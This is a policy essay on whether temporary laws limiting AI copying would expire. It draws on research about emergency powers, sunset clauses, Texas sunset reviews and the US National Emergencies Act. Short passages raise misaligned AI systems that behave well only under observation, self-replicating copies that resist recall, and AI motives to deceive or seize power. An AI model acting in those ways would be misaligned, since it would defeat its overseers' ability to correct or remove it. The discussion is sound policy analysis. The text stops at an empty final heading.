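# Would temporary limits on AI copying end? Lessons from emergency powers and sunset clauses

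## Temporary limits on AI copying and the question of when they end

A copy limit is a legal rule that forbids, caps or licenses AI copying. AI copying means making another running instance of an AI system, whether its owner or the system itself decides to do so. Some people who think AI systems could come to have moral claims also want governments to restrict copying until developers can show that the systems are safe. Developers would have to provide alignment verification, which is reliable evidence that an AI system has the aims it is supposed to have. A system with other aims is called misaligned.

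On this view the restriction is temporary. Governments have imposed many temporary restrictions during wars, epidemics and scientific scares. Some ended on the date set by law, while others lasted decades after the danger had passed. Whether a limit on AI copying would end depends partly on what it restricts and on the rules for ending it.

### What copying an AI system involves

A modern AI system consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. To run the system, an operator loads the file into the memory of specialised chips and starts a program that uses the numbers to process text or images. Each running process is called an instance. To create another instance, the operator copies the file to other chips and starts the program there, without repeating the training. The new instance can do everything the first one can. Shulman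 and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count this ease of exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. They note that a copied mind would start work fully formed, whereas human parents wait nine months for an infant.

Hardware limits the number of AI instances, but each instance needs less of it every year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year for leading models. A newer estimate in *Economic impact of AI*, the research group Epoch AI's collection of its own studies, puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. The stock of chips is also growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if instances become ten times cheaper to run and the hardware for running them grows 2.5 times in a year, about 25 times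 as many instances could run at a fixed level of ability. In practice, developers use much of the gain for more capable models, so the number of instances of the best systems grows more slowly, though it is still large. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped on AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (instances that carry out tasks on their own) at the same time with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones.

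At these growth rates, a fixed numerical cap would become much stricter over time, even if a legislature renewed it unchanged. Suppose a legislature caps the number of AI instances of a given ability at what existing hardware can run. If the 25-fold trend holds for two years, the same cap will allow less than one six-hundredth of what the hardware could then support.

A cap also has to define what counts as one copy, and it is unclear how it should. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or a second occurrence of the same one. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, likewise lists unclear criteria for counting digital minds as an obstacle to any claims they might make. A statute could avoid the philosophical question by counting running processes, but it would then treat a thousand brief instances as a thousand copies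 and one long-running instance as one.

Owners do nearly all AI copying today. When demand rises, a provider's software starts more instances under rules its engineers wrote, and a user who lets an agent start twenty helpers has decided on those copies too. Self-replication is copying that an AI system starts and carries out itself, without a human decision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it somewhat more narrowly, as a model putting a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. Evaluators now test leading models for this capability as one of several serious risks. A law against self-replication alone would hardly affect the ordinary business of AI companies, whereas a law against all AI copying would affect every data centre that serves customers.

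### The safety case and the interest in reproducing

The argument for temporary limits is that the number of copies should stay small enough to control as long as nobody can tell a trustworthy system from one that merely behaves well under observation. An operator who finds that one instance pursues the wrong aims can switch it off. Ten million instances of the same system share the same weights and so probably the same fault, and they may act on it together in more places than anyone can watch. Many copies can also earn money and gain influence, which makes them harder to remove. A government that restricts copying by mistake can lift the restriction later, with some loss, but it may have no way to recall copies that have spread and resist recall.

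The argument is strong where mistakes are irreversible, but restriction is also dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems with more freedom would start any takeover attempt from a stronger position, but that systems able to pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive people or seize power. A copy limit with no credible end would weaken this second effect, because a system would gain nothing by waiting.

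One argument against the limit is that digital minds might have an interest in reproducing. A digital mind is an AI system or other computer-based being whose interests would matter morally for its own sake. Having children matters deeply to many people, and liberal societies mostly leave the decision to those concerned. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. If a digital mind wanted successors as a person may want children, the fact that it is made of silicon would not justify ignoring that wish. It might also want a copy for reasons people lack, such as to continue its projects or to preserve its memories and character if its hardware failed. Shulman and Bostrom accept that limits on the reproduction of digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if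 a state applied them to humans.

Every step of this argument is open to dispute. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, and allows that current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. If digital minds are created, they may not care about reproducing, or companies may train them never to say that they do. *Futures with Digital Minds* raises this second possibility about claims to rights in general. The right to reproduce is unsettled even for humans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* entry lists as open questions whether procreative rights exist and what limits them.

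Shulman and Bostrom also give the best reason to think that some limit would be fair. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with that power, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have it. So the interest in reproducing, if it exists, probably does not rule out a copy limit. It does make an overlong limit more serious, because a ban that lasted ten years too long would wrong digital minds for all that time, whereas the same ban on copying mere software would only waste money.

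### Bostrom and Shulman's critical period

Writing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom and Shulman later addressed safety and moral status together. Their *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) lists many short theses on how humans and digital minds might live together, which they offer tentatively and do not officially endorse. One thesis is that misaligned AIs might threaten civilisation during a critical period, until law enforcement systems exist that can defend against them, and that society may therefore need additional protective measures in that period, such as regulating the creation of such AIs.

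Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restricting them for public safety, and may owe aligned ones something for the great benefit they bring. They think the case is especially strong where compensation can wait until intense safety measures are no longer needed. Because the AIs would have to be preserved until then, Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running a system on this would be reasonable. Deferring compensation lets society put safety first now and address fairness later, but it also makes the end of the restrictions more important, because the compensation will never come due if nobody declares the critical period over.

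Bostrom and Shulman tie the end of a temporary copying limit to society's capacity to cope with misaligned AIs, which is a different condition from being able to verify alignment. Police and security services might learn to contain misaligned systems before scientists can certify an aligned one, or the reverse, so a limit tied to one condition could last years longer than a limit tied to the other. They don't name an institution to judge when law enforcement has become adequate, or set an end date. The omission is reasonable because they were writing philosophical propositions and thought calls for government regulation were premature. The drafters of more recent bills and company statements have had to deal with the question in their own ways. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse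 them.

Several of their reasons for regulating AI reproduction do not depend on misalignment, which is a bigger problem for the promise that the limits will end. For example, once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about giving each AI instance one vote, which would hand most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Verifying alignment would not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a party that could prove its manufactured voters were loyal would have more reason to manufacture them.

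Welfare systems raise a similar problem. A basic income for every person can survive human population growth for a very long time, but not a population that multiplies in months. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if digital minds had an equal claim to the payment, an equal share would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. They also argue that the law would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, because firms and states that create minds for profit may lack the sympathies of parents. They consider consent a poor safeguard because an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

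A legislature could therefore still hear reasonable arguments for keeping its copy limit after everyone agreed that alignment had been verified. But those arguments support narrower rules than a general ban. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, which would protect elections without limiting copying. A statute that rests on all the grounds together has no obvious point at which to end, but one that names misalignment as its only ground leaves room for such rules to replace it.

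### The terms of temporary law

Lawyers and political scientists have a vocabulary for the ways in which restrictions end or fail to end.

- Emergency power: an authority that government may use only while a declared danger lasts. A governor may order people out of their homes during a declared hurricane emergency, and at no other time.
- Sunset clause: a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's income tax lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament always does.
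- Trigger: a stated condition whose fulfilment ends a restriction or forces a decision on ending it. A ban on garden hoses may end when the reservoirs reach a stated level.
- Review clause: a duty to examine a law at set times, without its ending if nothing is done. A minister may have to report every six months on whether a ban is still necessary, while the ban runs on even if the report never arrives.
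- Default: what happens to a restriction if nobody acts, which is that it continues or it lapses. A speed limit continues; a parking permit lapses.
- Review body: the institution that judges whether a restriction is still justified or its trigger has been met, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a scientific panel.
- Ratchet effect: the tendency of powers or spending that grew in a crisis not to return fully to their earlier level. US federal spending fell steeply after 1945 but never returned to its pre-war share of the economy.
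- Normalisation: the transfer of emergency powers into ordinary permanent law, as when a legislature writes a wartime search power into the criminal code.

Time limits on power date back at least to the Roman Republic, where a consul could name a dictator for up to six months to deal with a particular danger, usually a war. By the traditional account, the limit held for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. The limit had bound only men who lacked the power or the wish to change it. The modern sunset clause owes much to an American movement against bureaucracy in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, at the urging of the citizens' group Common Cause. The law closed regulatory agencies on set dates unless the legislature re-established them after a review. Around three dozen states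 passed similar laws within a few years, and Congress debated a federal version but did not enact one. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom closed a large agency.

### What would make a copy limit stop

Even if the case for a copy limit holds only until people can verify alignment, verification, which may prove hard, would not by itself repeal the limit. A review body would have to accept the evidence, and its finding would need some legal effect. Bostrom and Shulman expect trouble even among people of good will, because experts with direct access to an AI system might establish that it is trustworthy and still fail to convince the wider public. The outcome would then depend on the law's default. A limit that continues until somebody ends it would stay in force while the public had doubts, whereas one that lapses unless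 somebody renews it could end before anyone had verified the systems being copied.

Somebody would also have to want the limit to end. Companies that lose revenue under a general copy limit would press for its repeal from the start, probably before the evidence justified it. A ban on self-replication alone would cost them little, and digital minds, if there are any, would gain the most from ending it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that existing AI systems generally cannot argue effectively for interests that conflict with those of their makers and users, and would depend on human advocates.

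## What research finds on whether temporary powers last

The best-known explanation of why governments keep powers they took on in a crisis is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. The book concludes that much of the US federal government's growth in the twentieth century happened in a few short episodes, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each one the government shrank, but not to its earlier size. Later researchers have compared hundreds of emergencies in different countries, with more mixed results than Higgs's account would suggest.

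### Higgs's ratchet account

Higgs divides the growth of government around a crisis into five stages. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate. The crisis brings a sudden expansion, and government then stays near its new size while the danger lasts. When the danger passes, agencies close and spending falls. Higgs accepts that these cuts are often large. Finally, ordinary growth resumes, but government is now larger than it would have been without the crisis.

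By conventional measures, US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organisation that promotes the book. Higgs thinks these measures miss the more important change in what government has the authority to decide. Drafting soldiers, for example, gives a state a new kind of power over its citizens, whereas hiring more of them at market wages just increases its spending. Labour law is another of his examples. In 1918 President Wilson's War Labor Board protected the right to join a union and bargain collectively, in order to prevent strikes in war industries. The board closed in 1919, but during the Depression Congress wrote nearly the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. After the Supreme Court struck down that law, Congress put them in the Wagner Act of 1935, and they have remained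 in law since.

Higgs attributes the expansion partly to governments' wish to hide costs. People in a crisis want the government to act, but their support falls as they see how much it costs. Taxes make the cost obvious, so governments have a reason to prefer orders and prohibitions, whose costs fall on the people who obey them and are never added up. The cost of a copy limit would also be hidden, because the government would pay little for it and no budget would include the services that companies never offered because of it.

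Statistical tests of the ratchet have mostly used public spending, which is easy to measure, and their results are mixed. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a similar pattern in British spending in 1961, and economists who looked for it elsewhere have found evidence both for and against it. The results depend heavily on the trend a researcher assumes would have continued without the crisis. US federal spending was about 3 per cent of the economy in 1930, just under 10 per cent in 1940, over 40 per cent in 1944 and about 11 per cent in 1948. The war therefore left spending slightly above its 1940 level, but no higher than if the steep rise of the 1930s had continued. Higgs's theory is sensitive to the same assumption, because if growth slows enough after a crisis, government eventually returns to the size it would have reached anyway. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, interprets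 the evidence as supporting a lasting increase in the public sector. The article appeared in the *Independent Review*, whose founding editor was Higgs.

### Emergencies compared across countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the statistical work on states of emergency. Their *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that about nine in ten national constitutions have rules on who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers the government then gets. It also reports that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. To compare countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution on six points. Three concern how easily the government can declare an emergency, and three concern what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press.

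Bjørnskov and Voigt's chapter on how emergencies end, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), comes closest to the question of whether temporary powers last. They measured how quickly countries returned to their previous levels of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share returned very quickly, but some returned very slowly and in practice may never have done so. Countries took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

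That last result makes sense if governments are slower to give up powers they value more. But it is a correlation, and most of these powers differ greatly from a copy limit, which would restrict AI companies without letting a government jail its critics. If the pattern does carry over, it counts more against a licensing scheme than against a flat cap, which gives officials little discretion. A licensing scheme lets them decide how many instances of the most capable systems each company may run, and a government might be reluctant to give up that power.

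Governments also break the rules on emergencies fairly often. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, found that 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept the emergency going past the constitution's maximum term, so the share that ran too long is probably much smaller. They also found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Violations were more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because some governments bypassed a vote they expected to lose.

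The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was stronger. Countries with a good legal record can evidently break their own limits when the danger is unfamiliar and nearly everyone wants action.

Constitutions increasingly set a fixed period for an emergency and require the legislature to approve any extension. The share that do both rose from just under 19 per cent in 1979 to 35.9 per cent in 2017, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, another chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book. Only seventeen countries have removed emergency provisions from their constitutions, and all but Austria later restored them. These provisions can remain in place when no emergency is in force,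 so their persistence doesn't show that emergencies rarely end.

The extra powers do not seem to save lives either. Bjørnskov and Voigt also compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. For a given number of people affected, more died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. But the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so other features of those countries may partly explain it.

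The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency (*Autocratization by Decree*, 2020). They combined records of declared emergencies with country experts' ratings of democratic institutions, in which they found 54 cases of serious erosion or breakdown, and adjusted for other influences such as economic development and inequality (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). If the ordinary risk were 2 per cent a year, for example, it would rise to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

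In an earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore somewhat uncertain, and it is unclear how much of it the emergencies cause. In the draft, Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse. Leaders who already want to escape constitutional limits have a reason to declare an emergency, and a country in turmoil may lose its democracy with or without a declaration.

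### What an expiry date does

Ordinary statutes are closer to a copy limit than constitutional emergencies are, and many contain sunset clauses. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the main scholarly defence of these clauses, law professor Jacob Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference matters a great deal because passing anything through a legislature takes so much time and bargaining. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the first US Congress, during a debate on import duties. He argued that if the law had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. An end date lets the same president or house block renewal instead.

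Gersen mainly stresses that temporary laws let legislators learn. Legislators know little about a new danger when they first face it, and a temporary law commits them to decide again later, when they should know more, instead of leaving their first guess in place. He therefore thinks temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks, and uses American legislation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as his case study. He traces the idea to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Hamilton expected each vote to make legislators reconsider the need for an army and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

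Gersen doesn't think Hamilton was obviously right. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, because it seems to commit them to less, and then renew it with less scrutiny than a new proposal would get. A series of temporary laws could then keep in place a bad policy that would never have passed as a permanent law. But expiry dates do sometimes work. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent.

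Rebecca Kysar, a scholar of tax law, gives a less flattering explanation of why legislators like expiry dates. *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and her later work examine tax breaks that Congress grants for short periods and then extends. A company that depends on such a tax break has to lobby and donate again before each deadline, so legislators can gain repeatedly from the same favour. An end date also makes the tax break look cheaper in official budget forecasts. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research spending in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Legislators probably didn't learn something new about research before each extension. Gersen also lists extracting repeated donations among the effects of temporary law, though he thinks the benefits of temporary law are greater where a risk is new.

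Both accounts could be true of a copy limit. Legislators would have a lot to learn between one vote and the next, and they would be dealing with some of the richest companies in the world. Companies spend money to get tax breaks renewed, but most of the money spent on a copy limit would probably go towards getting it to expire. A company that already held a large licence, however, might pay to keep its competitors restricted.

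### Sunset reviews in Texas

Texas, one of the American states that adopted sunset laws in the 1970s, has kept unusually good records. Its 1977 law covers most state agencies, and the legislature usually renews them for twelve years at a time. Before an agency's closing date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission investigate whether the state still needs it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and makes recommendations. Its report *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 entities due for review over the next twelve years.

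Texas has conducted 603 sunset reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews, and closed another 54, about 9 for every 100, while moving or merging their functions. The results were similar in 2007, when the legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one outright and abolished another while transferring its functions, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007). An agency's chance of eventually closing is higher than these rates imply, because the same agency may be reviewed several times. Reviews of bodies that the process cannot abolish, such as river authorities, also lower the rates.

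Even closing an agency may change little. In 2025 legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass the bill to continue it, but they moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, and Texans could still buy tickets. When the bill to continue the transport department failed in 2009, the legislature held a short special session to keep the department open, according to the Texas Comptroller. It is hard to let an agency expire automatically when that would also stop road maintenance.

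Lobbyists can take advantage of this. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use sunset bills to enlarge government because legislators have to pass them. The foundation favours smaller government and may be overstating the problem, but its complaint resembles Kysar's.

The reviews seem to remove narrow restrictions more easily than whole agencies. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, covering low-risk work such as training guard dogs. The affected businesses needed nothing to replace them. This may be a better comparison for a copy limit than the survival of agencies, since ending a limit would also let people do something they could not do before. The comparison is still imperfect, because people might fear a misaligned AI system much more than unlicensed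 work of this kind.

### Posner and Vermeule's objection

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that there is any general ratchet by which rights lost in a crisis never fully return. Opponents of judicial deference to the government in emergencies had argued for such a ratchet in the debate after September 2001. Posner and Vermeule reply that the theory has no convincing mechanism. If officials and judges can change the rules when a danger arrives, it is not clear what would stop them from changing the rules back. They also argue that the losses from a true ratchet would accumulate, so that after two centuries of wars and panics Americans should have hardly any civil liberties left, yet they had far more in 2000 than in 1800.

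Posner and Vermeule add that a ratchet could run the other way if judges extended rights in quiet times and later governments could not withdraw them. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they argue that crises can also break up political arrangements that had stopped working. A change may therefore outlast its emergency because people found it useful. Higgs's example of union rights can be read this way, since many Americans would call the Wagner Act an achievement.

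The cross-country evidence supports their main point. A fair share of the countries in Bjørnskov and Voigt's sample returned quickly to their earlier level of rights, which could not have happened if every emergency worked as a ratchet. American history has examples of powers that ended and powers that lasted, sometimes from the same crisis. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917 and strengthened it with the Sedition Act in 1918. It repealed the Sedition Act within three years, but the Espionage Act is still in force.

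Their claim that no mechanism exists is much weaker. A president who can block a repeal is a mechanism, and so is an agency whose staff would lose their jobs, even if these operate only in some cases. Their test also concerns civil liberties as a whole, which can grow while a particular emergency law survives, so it doesn't show whether any one restriction will end.

### The powers that nobody studies

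Much of the literature starts from powers that lasted, since few people write books about a regulation that expired on time. This makes lasting powers look more typical than they are. Higgs's own material includes many powers that ended. The United States created powerful agencies in the Second World War to direct factories, allocate workers and control prices, and had closed nearly all of them by the end of 1947. A study that counted wartime agencies would find that most of them disappeared, even if government as a whole stayed larger.

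Bjørnskov and Voigt reduce the problem by including hundreds of emergencies whatever their outcome. But they deliberately study constitutional emergencies and leave out ordinary statutes, because a legislature can change a statute quickly in a crisis. A copy limit would almost certainly be a statute. Gersen writes that an overwhelming portion of the laws Congress passes are temporary, so there are a great many such laws, but the research described here gives no overall rate at which they end. The Texas figures do give a rate, but only for agencies that legislators mostly expected to keep.

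Counting only expired statutes can also lead to the opposite error of reporting too many endings. A law may count as ended even though the legislature has moved its contents into another law, as happened with the Texas lottery. An accurate count would have to track what people were forbidden to do, whichever law forbade it, and that takes far more work than checking dates.

### Why some powers persist

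Whether a restriction continues or expires by default has the clearest effect on how long it lasts. If it continues until somebody repeals it, its opponents need a majority, time on the legislative calendar and often the consent of a president or a second chamber. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on comparative constitutional design, argues that constitutions contain far more detail on how emergencies begin than on how they must end. If a restriction expires by default, its supporters have to secure its renewal. The Texas record suggests that supporters can usually win renewal if enough people depend on what would lapse.

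Once a power exists, some people also gain an interest in keeping it. An agency's staff want to keep their jobs, firms that profit from its rules defend them, and its officials often know more about the subject than anyone who might propose abolishing it. Friedrich Hayek worried particularly about the officials' expertise, because a legislature that asks experts whether a programme is necessary may be asking the people who run it. Higgs accepts that such interests matter but thinks they don't explain changes in how judges read the constitution. People who didn't create a power can also gain an interest in keeping it. Lührmann and Rooney note that when an opposition party defeats a leader who ruled by emergency, it has less reason to restore the old limits while it is consolidating its own control.

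A power can outlast its original purpose when governments find new uses for it. Congress gave the president authority over gold and foreign exchange in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, to help finance a war. In March 1933, more than fourteen years after the fighting stopped, Franklin Roosevelt used the same act to close the country's banks. Nobody had planned this in 1917, but the authority was available and using it was faster than passing a new law. Broad wording makes such reuse easier, and a limit on AI copying written to stop misaligned systems might later be used to ration electricity or protect jobs.

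Fear of blame gives officials a reason to keep a restriction they privately think is unnecessary. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. An official who lifts a safety rule will be blamed for the next accident, but usually faces much less blame for keeping it too long, because the people who would have benefited from lifting it seldom know who they are. None of the cross-country studies measures this effect directly, so the argument rests more on general knowledge of politics than on evidence about emergencies. The effect should be strongest where the feared accident is rare and catastrophic, as it is with misaligned AI.

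Finally, temporary powers can last because people get used to them. Higgs gives this more weight than the other mechanisms. He argues that citizens who have lived under controls find that the worst predictions did not come true, and that some of them build careers within the new system. But changes in attitude are hard to separate from other wartime changes, and people do not get used to every burden. The US government began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and workers soon took it for granted. It also rationed meat, which people noticed at every meal, and that rationing ended within months of victory. A copy limit would be more like the tax, since most people would never see the AI services it prevented.

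## The US National Emergencies Act: review duties without an automatic end

Franklin Roosevelt declared a national emergency when he closed the banks in March 1933, and it was still legally in force forty years later. A Senate committee discovered this almost by accident, according to *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The Senate had set up the committee in 1972 to study what would happen if Congress ended Harry Truman's 1950 Korean War emergency, the only one the senators knew about. The committee found three others still in force: Roosevelt's and two declared by Richard Nixon, one over a postal strike in 1970 that had lasted about a week and one over trade and the currency in 1971.

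The committee also identified 470 provisions of federal law that gave a president extra powers during an emergency. A declaration kept those powers available until somebody ended it, and nobody was required to consider ending it.

### How the 1976 Act was meant to work

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which Gerald Ford signed in September 1976. The Act ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president who declares an emergency must name the laws whose powers the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless, within the 90 days before the anniversary, the president gives notice that it will continue. Under the original Act, Congress could also end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that needs no presidential signature. Every six months, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency,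 according to the statute as printed in the U.S. House's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*.

Congressional leaders often block a proposal by leaving it in committee, so the Act set deadlines. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full house must vote within three days after that. The second house has the same timetable, so a majority could in principle end an emergency in little more than five weeks. Romano Mazzoli, a Democrat from Kentucky, told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies.

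The yearly lapse resembles a sunset clause, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress's six-monthly duty is only a review clause, so the concurrent resolution was the only strong check.

### The loss of the legislative veto

The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The government had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya whose visa had expired, but the House of Representatives overruled the decision by a resolution of its own, as immigration law allowed. The Court held that Congress can take such action only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Dozens of laws contained similar "legislative vetoes", and Congress had to rewrite them. In 1985 it amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the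 president can veto.

If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's will now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the committee of the 1970s and sponsored the amendment, thought Congress had lost little. He argued that a disagreement between Congress and the president would produce the same impasse under either procedure, and that Congress could still override a veto or withhold money. But under the 1976 design there would have been no impasse, because the emergency would have ended. Even after *Chadha*, Congress could have made emergencies lapse unless it approved them, but it didn't do so in 1985.

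The six-monthly reviews had failed even earlier. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed an emergency concerning Iran twice in 1980. Its chairman at the time was Frank Church, who had helped lead the committee whose work led to the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such discussion until 2005. Nothing happens if Congress misses the deadline, and both houses have come to treat the duty as a chance to vote if a member introduces a resolution.

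In October 2005, George Miller, a California Democrat, became the first member of Congress to introduce a resolution to end an emergency under the Act. President George W. Bush had used an emergency after Hurricane Katrina to suspend minimum wage rules for federally funded construction in the damaged area. Bush revoked the emergency 14 days after Miller introduced the resolution, just before the committee's deadline. The prospect of a recorded vote may have contributed to his decision, since some Republicans also opposed the suspension.

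### The emergencies still in force

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists 91 declarations. Presidents declared or renewed 47 of them in the year to 24 June 2026. Twenty-four of those 47 were more than ten years old, and six dated from before 2000.

| Declared | Subject | Latest renewal, as of June 2026 |
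|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Iranian government property | November 2025 |
| 1994 | Spread of weapons of mass destruction | November 2025 |
| 1995 | Development of Iranian oil | March 2026 |
| 1995 | Drug traffickers centred in Colombia | October 2025 |
| 1996 | Movement of ships near Cuba | February 2026 |
| 1997 | Sudan | October 2025 |

Other counts differ a little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50 in early 2026. Some declarations, including one over the 2009 influenza pandemic, are hard to classify because no president formally ended or renewed them.

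Jimmy Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025), which came to support a wider policy towards Iran. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the original substantive provisions of an emergency over Iraq but left the emergency itself in place, and Donald Trump renewed it in May 2026.

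The automatic lapse has seldom made a difference. One of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018, apparently because the previous renewal had come unusually early and nobody adjusted the date of the next one. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but Obama had declared a new one a year earlier that protected the same property.

Presidents do end emergencies they no longer want, such as those over Nicaragua in 1990 and Sierra Leone in 2004. Preset conditions helped end the emergency over South Africa in 1991. In a 1986 law, Congress had set five conditions for lifting its own sanctions, including the release of Nelson Mandela, and President George H. W. Bush declared that South Africa had met them. The African National Congress disputed that the government had freed all its political prisoners, but most of the conditions were events that anyone could observe.

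A president can also declare an emergency to keep an expired law's controls in force. The Export Administration Act, which controlled sales of sensitive technology abroad, was temporary, and Congress let it lapse several times. Each time, the president declared an emergency and used emergency powers to continue the controls. George W. Bush did so in August 2001, and presidents have kept renewing that emergency even though Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018. A limit on AI copying could stay in force after its sunset date in the same way, if a president could connect the copying with a foreign threat.

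A president has already used an existing emergency to address AI. In 2015 Obama declared an emergency over foreign hackers. In October 2023 Joe Biden relied on it in an executive order that told officials to write rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the emergency in force.

### Votes to end an emergency

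In February 2019 Congress gave Trump less money than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to use military construction funds. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. In September both houses passed a second resolution. Trump vetoed that too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him.

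Under the 1976 design, the first pair of votes would have ended the emergency in March 2019. Instead, it lasted until January 2021, when Biden revoked it on his first day in office. Trump declared it again on the first day of his second term.

Congress has enacted only one termination resolution, which ended the Covid-19 emergency that Trump declared in March 2020 and Biden continued. The Senate voted to end the emergency twice in 2022, but the Democratic-controlled House did not take up either resolution. After Republicans won the House, it passed a new resolution by 229–197 in February 2023, and the Senate followed by 68–23. Biden opposed the measure but signed it on 10 April. His administration had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May, so Congress brought the end forward by about a month.

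Procedure does not explain every long emergency. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five emergencies used to impose sanctions, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Each resolution got at most 30 votes in favor and at least 381 against. Members of Congress may have wanted to keep the sanctions whether or not they thought each situation was still an emergency. The veto matters most when Congress and the president disagree, as they did over the border wall.

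### Emergency tariffs

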